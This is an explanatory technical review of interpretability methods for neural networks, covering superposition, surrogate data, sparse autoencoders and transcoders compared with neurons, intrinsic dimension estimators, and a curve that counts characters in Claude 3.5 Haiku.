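Gurnee and colleagues found cases in which a group of neurons detected a compound much better than any one of them did. In early layers, many neurons seemed to detect a compound such as "social security" almost perfectly when tested only on related phrases. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. But the sum of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the data. Each neuron also responded to other phrases, but the three had few of these in common.

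They consider this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. It is good evidence that several polysemantic neurons jointly represent a phrase. But it doesn't establish how many features the layer represents, which the strict definition of superposition requires.

In middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to only one context, such as French text or Go code. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other languages. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they can't prove these neurons are monosemantic, since a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in their data.

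A feature can take several neurons to detect without being in superposition. A layer might have separate neurons for football players, hockey players and other athletes, so that a probe for athletes in general needs all of them. Checking which neurons are active together can identify this case, because each athlete would activate only one. Combined features, such as "living female footballer", are harder to distinguish from superposition. A layer could represent this one with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, and all three would be active at once, as they might be in superposition.

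The choice of negative examples also affects the result. One neuron appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers very well, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to lower its score.

### Surrogate data

A pattern across a whole layer may simply follow from how each unit is tuned. If many units respond to an angle θ as cos(θ − φ), each with its own preferred angle φ, the layer's activations lie in a plane and trace an ellipse, or a circle if the preferred angles are evenly spaced. A plot of the first two principal components will show this loop. The loop describes the layer correctly but adds no information beyond the units' cosine tuning. More complicated shapes can also have simple causes. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* studies populations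 whose tuning curves have the same shape but are shifted to different preferred values, an arrangement found in many brain regions.

To test whether simpler properties of the data explain a population-level pattern, researchers can generate surrogate data that keep those properties but are otherwise random. If the pattern is just as strong in the surrogates, the simpler properties are enough to explain it. For example, shuffling each unit's column of the activation matrix separately preserves how often the unit takes each value but removes any relationship between units.

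In the three-feature layer, with each feature present in 10% of inputs, the two units have equal variance and no covariance. Shuffling preserves both properties, so PCA gives the same result as before, apart from sampling error. Equal variance in every direction is therefore no evidence of structure beyond the separate units. However, the original rows occupy only seven points, while the shuffled rows can occupy 15, because unit 1 has five possible values and unit 2 has three. The seven-point arrangement therefore depends on how the units vary together.

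Shuffling is often too easy a test, since real units are nearly always correlated. In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed a stricter test for brain recordings, using surrogate data that keep the correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions but are otherwise random. They used it to re-examine two published findings about populations in the prefrontal and motor cortices. The same idea would help with the wave patterns PCA finds in smooth data, because surrogates with the same smoothness would show similar waves.

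If a pattern passes the test, the properties that the surrogates preserve aren't enough to produce it, but this doesn't show that the network uses the pattern. The network could also use a pattern that fails the test. For example, a later layer could use the loop produced by cosine-tuned units.

### The level of analysis as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the choice of level of analysis as a hypothesis. They think people tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whichever level their method gave promising results. Someone who finds a selective unit should check whether the rest of the population can support the same computation, and someone who finds a population-level pattern should check whether a few units are enough to explain the behaviour. The choice also depends on what the researcher wants to explain, and they don't expect every study to test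 every level.

Interventions can distinguish between explanations that recordings leave open. For example, before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both hemispheres of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. This could mean that each hemisphere maintains the plan alone, that both keep copies, or that each depends on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. The results suggest that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

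They also recommend checking which parts of an explanation still hold when the network changes. They cite studies in which language models of different sizes, or at different stages of training, implemented much the same algorithm with different components. An explanation in terms of particular units would not carry over from one of those models to another, even if it was accurate for the first.

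He and colleagues make a related argument using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, which algorithm and representations it uses, and what physically implements them. They place population geometry at the level of algorithms and representations, and unit selectivity at the level of implementation. On this view, the two kinds of analysis answer different questions, but findings at one level limit the possible explanations at the other.

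Both papers propose an approach but don't test whether it leads to better explanations. Evidence from another level can also be ambiguous. A behaviour that survives the removal of a selective unit might depend on a distributed code or just on a duplicate of that unit. Removing both copies would help distinguish these explanations, but only if the researcher can find the duplicate.

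## Learned dictionaries, and direct comparisons with units and principal components

Like principal component analysis, a sparse autoencoder takes in a layer's whole activation vector, but it returns a list of entries, called latents, that researchers can study one at a time, as they do units. Each latent has its own direction in activation space and its own column of activations to sort, describe or ablate. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Researchers often call latents "features", although a latent may not match any property that the network represents.

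### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list f with one number per latent. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation of h:

f = g(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions, and there are usually several times as many of them as the layer has units. The function g sets most of the numbers in f to zero. It may be a ReLU, a TopK rule that keeps only the k largest numbers, or a JumpReLU, which keeps a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Training minimises

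‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents and λ is the penalty for each one. TopK doesn't need this penalty because k already limits the number of active latents. Without a penalty or a limit, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could reconstruct every vector in infinitely many ways, all with the same reconstruction error.

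Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the Claude 3 Sonnet latents are ever active. These sizes are not estimates of how many features the models have.

### Why sparsity can recover A, B and C

In the version of the three-feature example where A, B and C are each independently present in 10% of inputs, PCA returns two arbitrary perpendicular components. Some sets of directions describe these inputs with fewer non-zero numbers than others. An input with only A needs one non-zero number if the dictionary contains A's direction, and two if A's direction lies between perpendicular axes.

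A sparse autoencoder could have three latents with A, B and C as their encoder and decoder directions, a ReLU and no constants. It would exactly reconstruct any input containing a single feature, using one latent. When A and C occur together, it would activate both latents at 0.5 and return (0.5, 0) instead of (1, 0), a squared error of 0.25. Only 2.7% of inputs contain exactly two features, so the average error would be small.

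| Directions in the dictionary | Active latents per input | Squared error per input |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions along each unit's axis | 0.45 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| A, B, C and their opposites | 0.27 | 0 |

If λ is above about 0.044, the loss is lower for A, B and C than for the axes. PCA can't make this distinction, because rotating the axes leaves the total variance the same but changes how many numbers are zero. The distinction also depends on the features being rare. If each were present in half the inputs, λ would have to be above 0.75.

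The table's last row shows how a larger dictionary can go wrong. A and C together produce (1, 0), which is −B. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.7, only a latent for −B responds to this input, and it reconstructs the input perfectly. Adding latents for −A, −B and −C therefore makes the reconstruction more accurate and sparser. But the dictionary would then have six latents for three features, and three of those latents would represent pairs of features.

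Shi and colleagues warn that better reconstruction and sparsity do not show that a dictionary contains the directions that generated the data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions, though these pairs may have other causes.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, not how the network computes them. A transcoder has the same structure but is trained to predict the output of a feed-forward (MLP) layer from that layer's input. If x is the input and y the output, training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² instead of ‖x − x̂‖², again with a limit on the number of active latents.

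Each transcoder latent reads from the layer's input along its encoder direction and adds to the output along its decoder direction. A neuron does the same with its incoming and outgoing weights. Researchers can therefore use transcoder latents in place of neurons when they trace a computation from layer to layer. They can check directly whether a latent has the same weights as a neuron.

### Comparisons in vision

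In an early comparison, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored each direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most, measured with a separate vision network. They compared the 256 neurons in a layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, with directions from PCA, a sparse autoencoder and several other methods. One of these was K-means, which sorted the activation vectors into clusters and took the centre of each cluster as a direction. K-means scored highest, averaging −0.0159 on the score's arbitrary scale, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder.

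Klindt and colleagues consider the result consistent with superposition. But K-means groups images that the network represents similarly, so the top images for a cluster's centre are likely to look alike, which gives K-means an advantage on this measure. K-means also did equally well with 128 clusters, half the number of neurons. The improvement therefore did not require more directions than dimensions, and orthogonal features that are not aligned with the neuron axes could also explain it.

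In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 participants to study this question. The participants did the task that Borowski and colleagues designed, again with strongly and weakly activating images as references. The study used 80 neurons from ResNet50 and 80 from VGG16, an older classifier.

For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the layer's activations on them. This method approximates the activation matrix as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

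A ≈ ZDᵀ

The ten columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and Z gives the strength of each direction in each image. Colin and colleagues kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. They preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder because activations after a ReLU can't be negative and the method is less sensitive to training settings.

In the first ResNet50 experiment, people chose correctly 83.5% of the time for dictionary directions and 78.8% for neurons. But they could sometimes succeed by noticing that all the strongly activating images showed monkeys, for example, and the others did not. The later experiments therefore matched the categories in the two sets of images as closely as possible.

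| Network, with matched categories | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

ResNet50 was significantly more interpretable than the other network when people judged dictionary directions, but not when they judged neurons. People also did better on dictionary directions from deeper layers, but the corresponding trend for neurons was not significant in either network.

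Clear images would be less useful if they came from directions that did not affect the classifier's output, so Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the output was to each direction. The dictionary directions mattered about as much as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16.

They attribute the change in ranking to greater superposition in ResNet50. Their evidence is a score of how closely dictionary directions line up with single neurons, which runs from 0 for a direction spread evenly over all neurons to 1 for a direction along one neuron. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 0.45. But the score doesn't measure superposition. In a layer of four neurons, the directions (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) each score only 0.59, although they are orthogonal and share no neurons.

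The experiment is still good evidence that people find the chosen directions clearer than the neurons they came from, but it did not test whether a dictionary describes a neuron completely. If the same procedure recovered only A from unit 1's top images because A is more common than C, people would do well on A's images and never see C.

### Opposite verdicts on language models

Two 2025 papers compared sparse autoencoders with simpler alternatives in language models and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) favoured sparse autoencoders in *The Knowledge Microscope*. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries trained on Gemma-2 models, to study how the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters complete factual statements.

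They first compared methods for finding directions in MLP activations. In the larger model, ablating the most active sparse autoencoder latents lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 78%. This was around 1.3 times the drop for the strongest alternative, independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. The latents also scored about twice as high as ICA on interpretability, measured with a simulation test like that of Bills and colleagues. PCA did worse than sparse autoencoders on both measures in both models.

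Chen and colleagues then compared latents with MLP neurons that an earlier method had identified as important for facts. Latents from the residual stream after the MLP layer lowered the probability by about 85%, almost twice as much as the neurons, and their interpretability score was about four times as high. Latents from the MLP activations, where the neurons are, lowered the probability nearly as much as the residual-stream latents. The residual stream also carries information from earlier layers, but that could explain only part of the difference in effect between its latents and the neurons.

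However, Chen and colleagues ablated neurons and latents differently. They set a neuron's activation to zero, but to ablate a latent, they replaced the whole activation vector with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction without that latent. The drop in probability after ablating a latent therefore includes any drop caused by reconstruction error. For example, if the reconstruction alone lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, and leaving out the latent lowers it further to 0.4, the measured drop is 50%, but removing the latent lowers the reconstructed model's probability by only 20%. A fairer baseline would be the reconstruction with every latent intact.

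They also used the latents to decide which weights to change so that a model would forget invented private details, such as a person's social security number. After this editing, models failed to answer about 70% of reworded questions about the details and still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly. After neuron-based editing, the figures were about 25% and 20%. This is useful support because it tests the edited model itself, without substituting a reconstruction. However, the neuron-based method erased all of a neuron's outgoing weights, while the latent-based method could erase individual weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of basis.

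Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage for sparse autoencoders in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Their test starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity the model computes. For example, a model adding 17 + 25 might represent whether to carry a one. The test replaces the supposed carry signal with its value from 30 + 47, where there is no carry. If the researcher has chosen the right part of the activation vector, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such replacements that produce the predicted output.

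Mueller and colleagues trained masks to choose which raw dimensions, principal components or sparse autoencoder latents to replace. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the predicted outputs to learn new directions. The table gives scores averaged across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

| Quantity | DAS | Raw dimensions | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
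| Position of the correct choice (science) | 74% | 69% | 72% | 55% | 47% |
| Position of the correct choice (colours) | 77% | 66% | 53% | 58% | 46% |
| A city's continent | 75% | 68% | 62% | 64% | 53% |
| Carried one in addition | 54% | 47% | 37% | 38% | 35% |

DAS did best in every row, as expected, since it was the only method that learned its directions from the task. Raw dimensions beat sparse autoencoders in every row and PCA in every row but the first. PCA may have done poorly on the colour questions because there were only about 100 examples. No method did well on the carried one, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable or may represent it nonlinearly.

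### Why the verdicts differ

Mueller and colleagues call any coordinate of a hidden vector a neuron. In these tasks, they used coordinates of the residual stream, whereas Chen and colleagues used neurons inside the MLP layers, where the basis is privileged. The benchmark's result is therefore not direct evidence about MLP neurons.

The papers also measure different effects. Chen and colleagues' ablation score rises whenever the correct answer becomes less likely, even if the ablation damages much else. Mueller and colleagues require the output to change in a particular way, and in the city questions they also check that replacing one attribute leaves the others unchanged. In the three-feature example, removing unit 1 eliminates B, so it would get a perfect score for damage to B. It also removes a quarter of A and C, which would lower its score in a test of precise control.

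The selection method also matters, because a mask trained on the task can combine many coordinates, so the raw dimensions can do well even if each one is polysemantic. The sparse autoencoders came from public collections trained to reconstruct activations in general, and their latents may not have divided those activations in the way the task required. Only Chen and colleagues measured how easy the components were to describe. Researchers who have labelled examples and want to control one known variable have good reason to use DAS, but those exploring a layer without a hypothesis may still learn more from latents.

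### Sparse circuits made of neurons

In 2026, Arora and colleagues strengthened the case for neurons by showing that earlier comparisons had put them at a disadvantage. They searched Llama-3.1 8B for circuits, or small sets of components, that account for subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to select components for each type of sentence and 40 held-out pairs to test them.

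They tested each circuit for faithfulness and completeness. For faithfulness, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. For completeness, they fixed the circuit instead and took the same measurement. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

Previous studies had usually treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons. That output comes after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons' activations, and its space has no privileged basis. The circuits were about 100 times smaller when the activations were measured before this matrix.

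The remaining gap came largely from how researchers estimated each component's importance. A common method, integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points between two activations and can give noisy results in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed for a given input and needs only one gradient calculation. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neuron circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder latents.

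The neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic. If a neuron responds to both plural subjects and chemical formulae, researchers using a dataset with no chemistry will see only its role in subject-verb agreement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that neurons are useful for tracing a specific behaviour than that each neuron can be given a single description.

According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Mengyu Ye and others also found in 2025 that MLP neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks when thresholded and treated like sparse autoencoder latents. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes evidence of sparse computation by neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It also mentions Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that generalise repeatedly across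 related patterns. If so, some neurons that look polysemantic may respond to things whose connection the observer has missed.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add to the neurons already in the model. They compared 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They called a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the weights of the same neuron.

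Neuron features were a minority of the latents but accounted for about half or more of all latent activations in the later layers of most models. In one series of Gemma 3 transcoders, measured about two thirds of the way through each model, their share of the dictionary rose from 5.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model, and their share of activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%. Neuron features were much less common in early layers.

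The figures depend on how researchers train the transcoder. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about two thirds of the way through the model, neuron features accounted for at most a quarter of activations in the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained. In the public Gemma Scope transcoders, the share at that depth was about 64% to 67%.

They trained pairs of these TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, or seed, to see which latents were reproducible. They counted a latent as shared if the other transcoder had a latent with closely matching encoder and decoder directions.

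| Latents in the dictionary | Shared between seeds | Shared and matched to a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger slightly more than doubled the number of shared latents. In the largest dictionary, only 2% of latents were shared, about as many as the layer's 20,480 neurons when each sign counts separately. Neuron features made up most of the shared latents in most configurations, but less than half in the largest dictionary. Some latents that don't copy a neuron are therefore reproducible, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not work out what they represent.

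### Faithfulness to the layer's computation

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately and still respond differently from the layer when the input changes. To check for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input coordinate on each output coordinate. They treated each matrix as one long vector and computed the cosine similarity between the two.

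In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same score, while the other latents alone gave about 0.05. This is evidence that the other latents do not reproduce how the layer responds to small changes. A latent that accurately combined several neurons should also raise the score, although the measure suits neuron features because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions, where the results could differ.

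They found more direct evidence of an effect on behaviour in Llama-3.1 8B. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and public transcoders for the model contained neuron features matching these neurons. Ablating the contributions of these features lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the model's MLP layers with simplified versions that kept only the most active neurons. These versions did badly at first, but adding a learned linear correction to each layer's output brought the predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They trained the correction partly to minimise this divergence and don't report giving the public transcoders similar extra training, so some of the advantage may come from the correction rather than the neurons.

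### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output much more accurately than neurons with this correction, and the weaker activations of transcoder latents were easier to interpret than those of neurons.

The transcoder's latents had their clearest advantage over neurons on specific word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 pairs from web text and looked for the single neuron or latent that best detected each one. The text that most activated the best latents contained the pair in 75.6% of cases. The text that most activated the best neurons almost never did, even though those neurons ranked a passage with the pair above one without it 98.8% of the time on average.

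These results are compatible because a neuron can respond strongly to a pair and even more strongly to something else that is too rare in the test set to lower its score. The neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers is similar.

A model with more neurons may need fewer learned directions for such details. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate groups of neurons and uses only some of them for each token. In this model, the best neuron's top text contained the pair in 20.1% of cases, well above the result for the models without such groups but far below the transcoder's.

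Latents can also separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, but the transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that recombining neurons can resolve real polysemanticity. They are unsure how far the model itself represents the concepts that appear in transcoder latents but not in single neurons.

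### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem with seeds as transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds disagreed on most of their latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* adds that even when two runs learn similar directions, those directions often activate differently on the same inputs. It calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same directions and activations, ignoring the order and signs of the latents.

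Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better agreement between seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 Small with about 32 active latents per input. One design, MP-SAE, explained 98% of the variance, while a ReLU design explained 87%. But on one measure of agreement between seeds, where 1 means a perfect match, MP-SAE scored 0.64 and the ReLU design scored 0.86. On a second measure they scored 0.87 and 0.91, so the measured disagreement also depends on how researchers match the latents.

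The starting weights can determine much of the result. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, latents that did not match a neuron often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Starting each encoder direction near a neuron's direction instead raised the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Two very different sets of directions can therefore fit the same layer about equally well.

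Dictionary size also changes what the latents mean. A larger dictionary may split a general concept into narrower ones, or a smooth curve of activations into many pieces. In a related problem called absorption, a latent for a general property stops responding to cases that have their own latent. For example, a latent for words beginning with L might not respond to "lion" if another latent responds to lions. Shi and colleagues report that absorption usually gets worse as dictionaries grow. An exception is the Matryoshka design, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones so that the first latents must remain useful without the rest.

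Chen and colleagues concluded that dictionary size made little difference to their results. They compared the positions of active latents in dictionaries of different widths and found an overlap of at least 87%. However, a latent's position in an ordinary sparse autoencoder is an arbitrary index number. Reordering the latents would change their positions without changing the dictionary, so overlap in positions is weak evidence that two dictionaries contain the same concepts.

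Training also rewards latents for reconstructing variation in the activations whether or not the rest of the network uses it. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added further corrections to their simplified MLP layers, the reconstruction improved but the model's predictions came no closer to the original's. Some of the variation those corrections captured was therefore irrelevant to the output on the text they tested. A latent that represents such variation could have a clear description and top examples that all match it, but ablating the latent would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

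## Concepts that lie along curves and surfaces

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder has a single direction, which suits a feature that is either present or absent better than a quantity with many values, such as the day of the week. Researchers have often found that activations follow a curve as such a quantity changes, rather than moving farther along one direction as it increases. Curves, surfaces and similar shapes with more dimensions are called manifolds.

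Suppose that a layer represents the days of the week in two dimensions, with day k at

γ(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The seven points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days three apart are 1.95 apart, and Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Points on a straight line could not have these distances, because the first and last days would be at opposite ends.

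A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. For a circle it is 1, since an angle specifies the position. But a circle spans two linear dimensions, a helix spans three, and a curve that keeps twisting can span many more. Principal component analysis measures the number of linear dimensions, not the intrinsic dimension.

In 2024, Joshua Engels and others reported that language models represent days and months in circles. They also wrote positions on the weekday circle directly into a model's activations, as Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) describe in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

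### Distances along a curve

The straight-line distance between two activation vectors cuts across any bends in the manifold. Joshua Tenenbaum, Vin de Silva and John Langford introduced Isomap in 2000 to measure distance along the manifold instead. It has three steps:

1. Link each row of the activation matrix to its k nearest neighbours, and record the length of each link.
2. For every pair of rows, find the shortest route along the links and add up the lengths.
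3. Place the rows in a space with few dimensions so that their straight-line distances match the route lengths as closely as possible.

If seven points are spaced 30 degrees apart along a half circle of radius 1, the two ends are 2 apart in a straight line. The route between them through the other points has six links of 0.52 each, totaling 3.11, close to the arc's true length of 3.14. Isomap uses the route length as the distance, so it lays the points out along a line. It can't do this for a whole circle, so the days of the week would still need two dimensions.

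If k is too small, the graph can break into separate pieces. If k is too large, a link can cross the gap between two parts of a curve that pass close to each other. One such link can shorten many routes, and a link between the two ends can make an open curve look like a closed loop.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) estimates intrinsic dimension from only the distances r₁ and r₂ between each row and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The volume within a distance r of a point grows as r to the power d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. When d is large, a small increase in distance therefore adds much more volume, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first.

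If the points are equally dense around a row out to its second neighbour, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ has the probability density

f(μ) = dμ^(−d−1)

for μ of at least 1. The density of the points cancels out, so it doesn't appear in the formula. For N rows, the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable is

d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

Here is the calculation for five rows:

| Row | r₁ | r₂ | r₂/r₁ | ln(r₂/r₁) |
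|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.099 |

The logarithms add up to 2.47, so the estimate is 5/2.47, or about 2.0. Five rows are far too few in practice, because the standard error is roughly d/√N, which is 0.9 here and would be 0.04 with 2,500 rows.

Facco and colleagues used the same distribution but fitted a straight line to the sorted ratios, which let them discard the largest 10%. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions), they estimated a dimension of 2.01. Discarding the largest ratios made no difference there, but for 20-dimensional data with extreme outliers, it raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

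The estimate also depends on the number of points. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to 50,000 points on a plane. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2. With many more points, the nearest neighbours were so close together that the noise affected their distances, and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which the result is stable. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and shows how the dimension changes with scale.

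Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be too high or too low. Facco and colleagues found overestimates for data with sharp boundaries, while Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, reports underestimates on synthetic data of known dimension.

Averages are a poor input for this method. The average activations for each value of a quantity may be almost evenly spaced along a curve, so that each has a neighbour at nearly the same distance on either side. If every ratio were 1.1, the estimate would be 10.5, while the intrinsic dimension of a curve is 1. The method needs individual rows, with duplicates removed because they make r₁ zero.

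### A curve that counts characters

The most detailed study of such a curve in a language model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens without direct information about their length in characters. To predict a line break, it has to track the number of characters already on the line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line.

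The data consisted of ordinary prose, stripped of its line breaks and rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

A linear readout predicted the character count from the residual stream almost perfectly after the first two layers, with an R² of 0.985. This result is consistent with the count lying along one direction, or along a curve that rises steadily in one direction while twisting in others. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, the averages formed a twisting curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, since the count specifies the position on it, but it took six components to explain 95% of the variance.

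PCA gives wave-shaped components for almost any smooth sequence, so the twisting alone is weak evidence. Gurnee and colleagues also explain why such a shape would be useful. On a straight line, 150 counts would need an enormous range of values to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable above the noise, and giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions separates nearby counts while keeping all the vectors at similar lengths. In the best low-dimensional version of this arrangement, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the average activations, the weights of trained probes and the directions of learned features.

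### How attention heads use the curve and build it

The model represents the line width on a second curve. An attention head can compare the two by taking the inner product of a query vector for the count and a key vector for the width. In a simplified version where both curves are circles, the count i is at angle ωi and the width k at angle ωk. If the head rotates the count by an extra angle ωm, the inner product is

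cos(ω(k − i − m))

The attention score is largest when exactly m characters remain in the line, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in roughly this way. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head applies its query and key weights, the vector for each count is almost perfectly aligned with the vector for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches.

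One head alone can't give the number of remaining characters precisely enough, since its output is similar when 5 and when 17 remain. Other heads have different offsets, and their outputs change most over different ranges. The heads' outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions that separates all the relevant values.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate activations where the word fits from those where it does not. A boundary calculated from average activations had a 91% chance of ranking a token followed by a line break above one that was not.

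The count also comes from several heads. In the first layer, each important head attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads make this switch at different distances from the line break. Each head's output gives a rough character count, based on the number of tokens and an average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens.

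Each head's output in this layer lies close to a straight line, but their sum is curved. For example, suppose one head's output moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) over the first half of a line of text, and another's moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1) over the second half. Their sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (1, 1). Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raised it to 0.97.

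### Testing the count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that contains the count curve and compared the result with removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. They note that a subspace found by PCA could also contain unrelated features in superposition, but consider this less likely here because the count is active at almost every token.

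A more precise intervention changed the count without removing it. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count:

a′ = a − μ_true + μ_new

Making this change within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. This is good evidence that the model uses positions on the curve, although the paper reports this intervention for only one prompt.

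They also used their explanation to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely next token. The few with a large effect mostly resembled code or separators. The more an insertion drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break, the more it tended to affect the prediction. This test is especially useful because it changes only the text, so it can't create activations that no input would produce.

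### The same computation as features and as geometry

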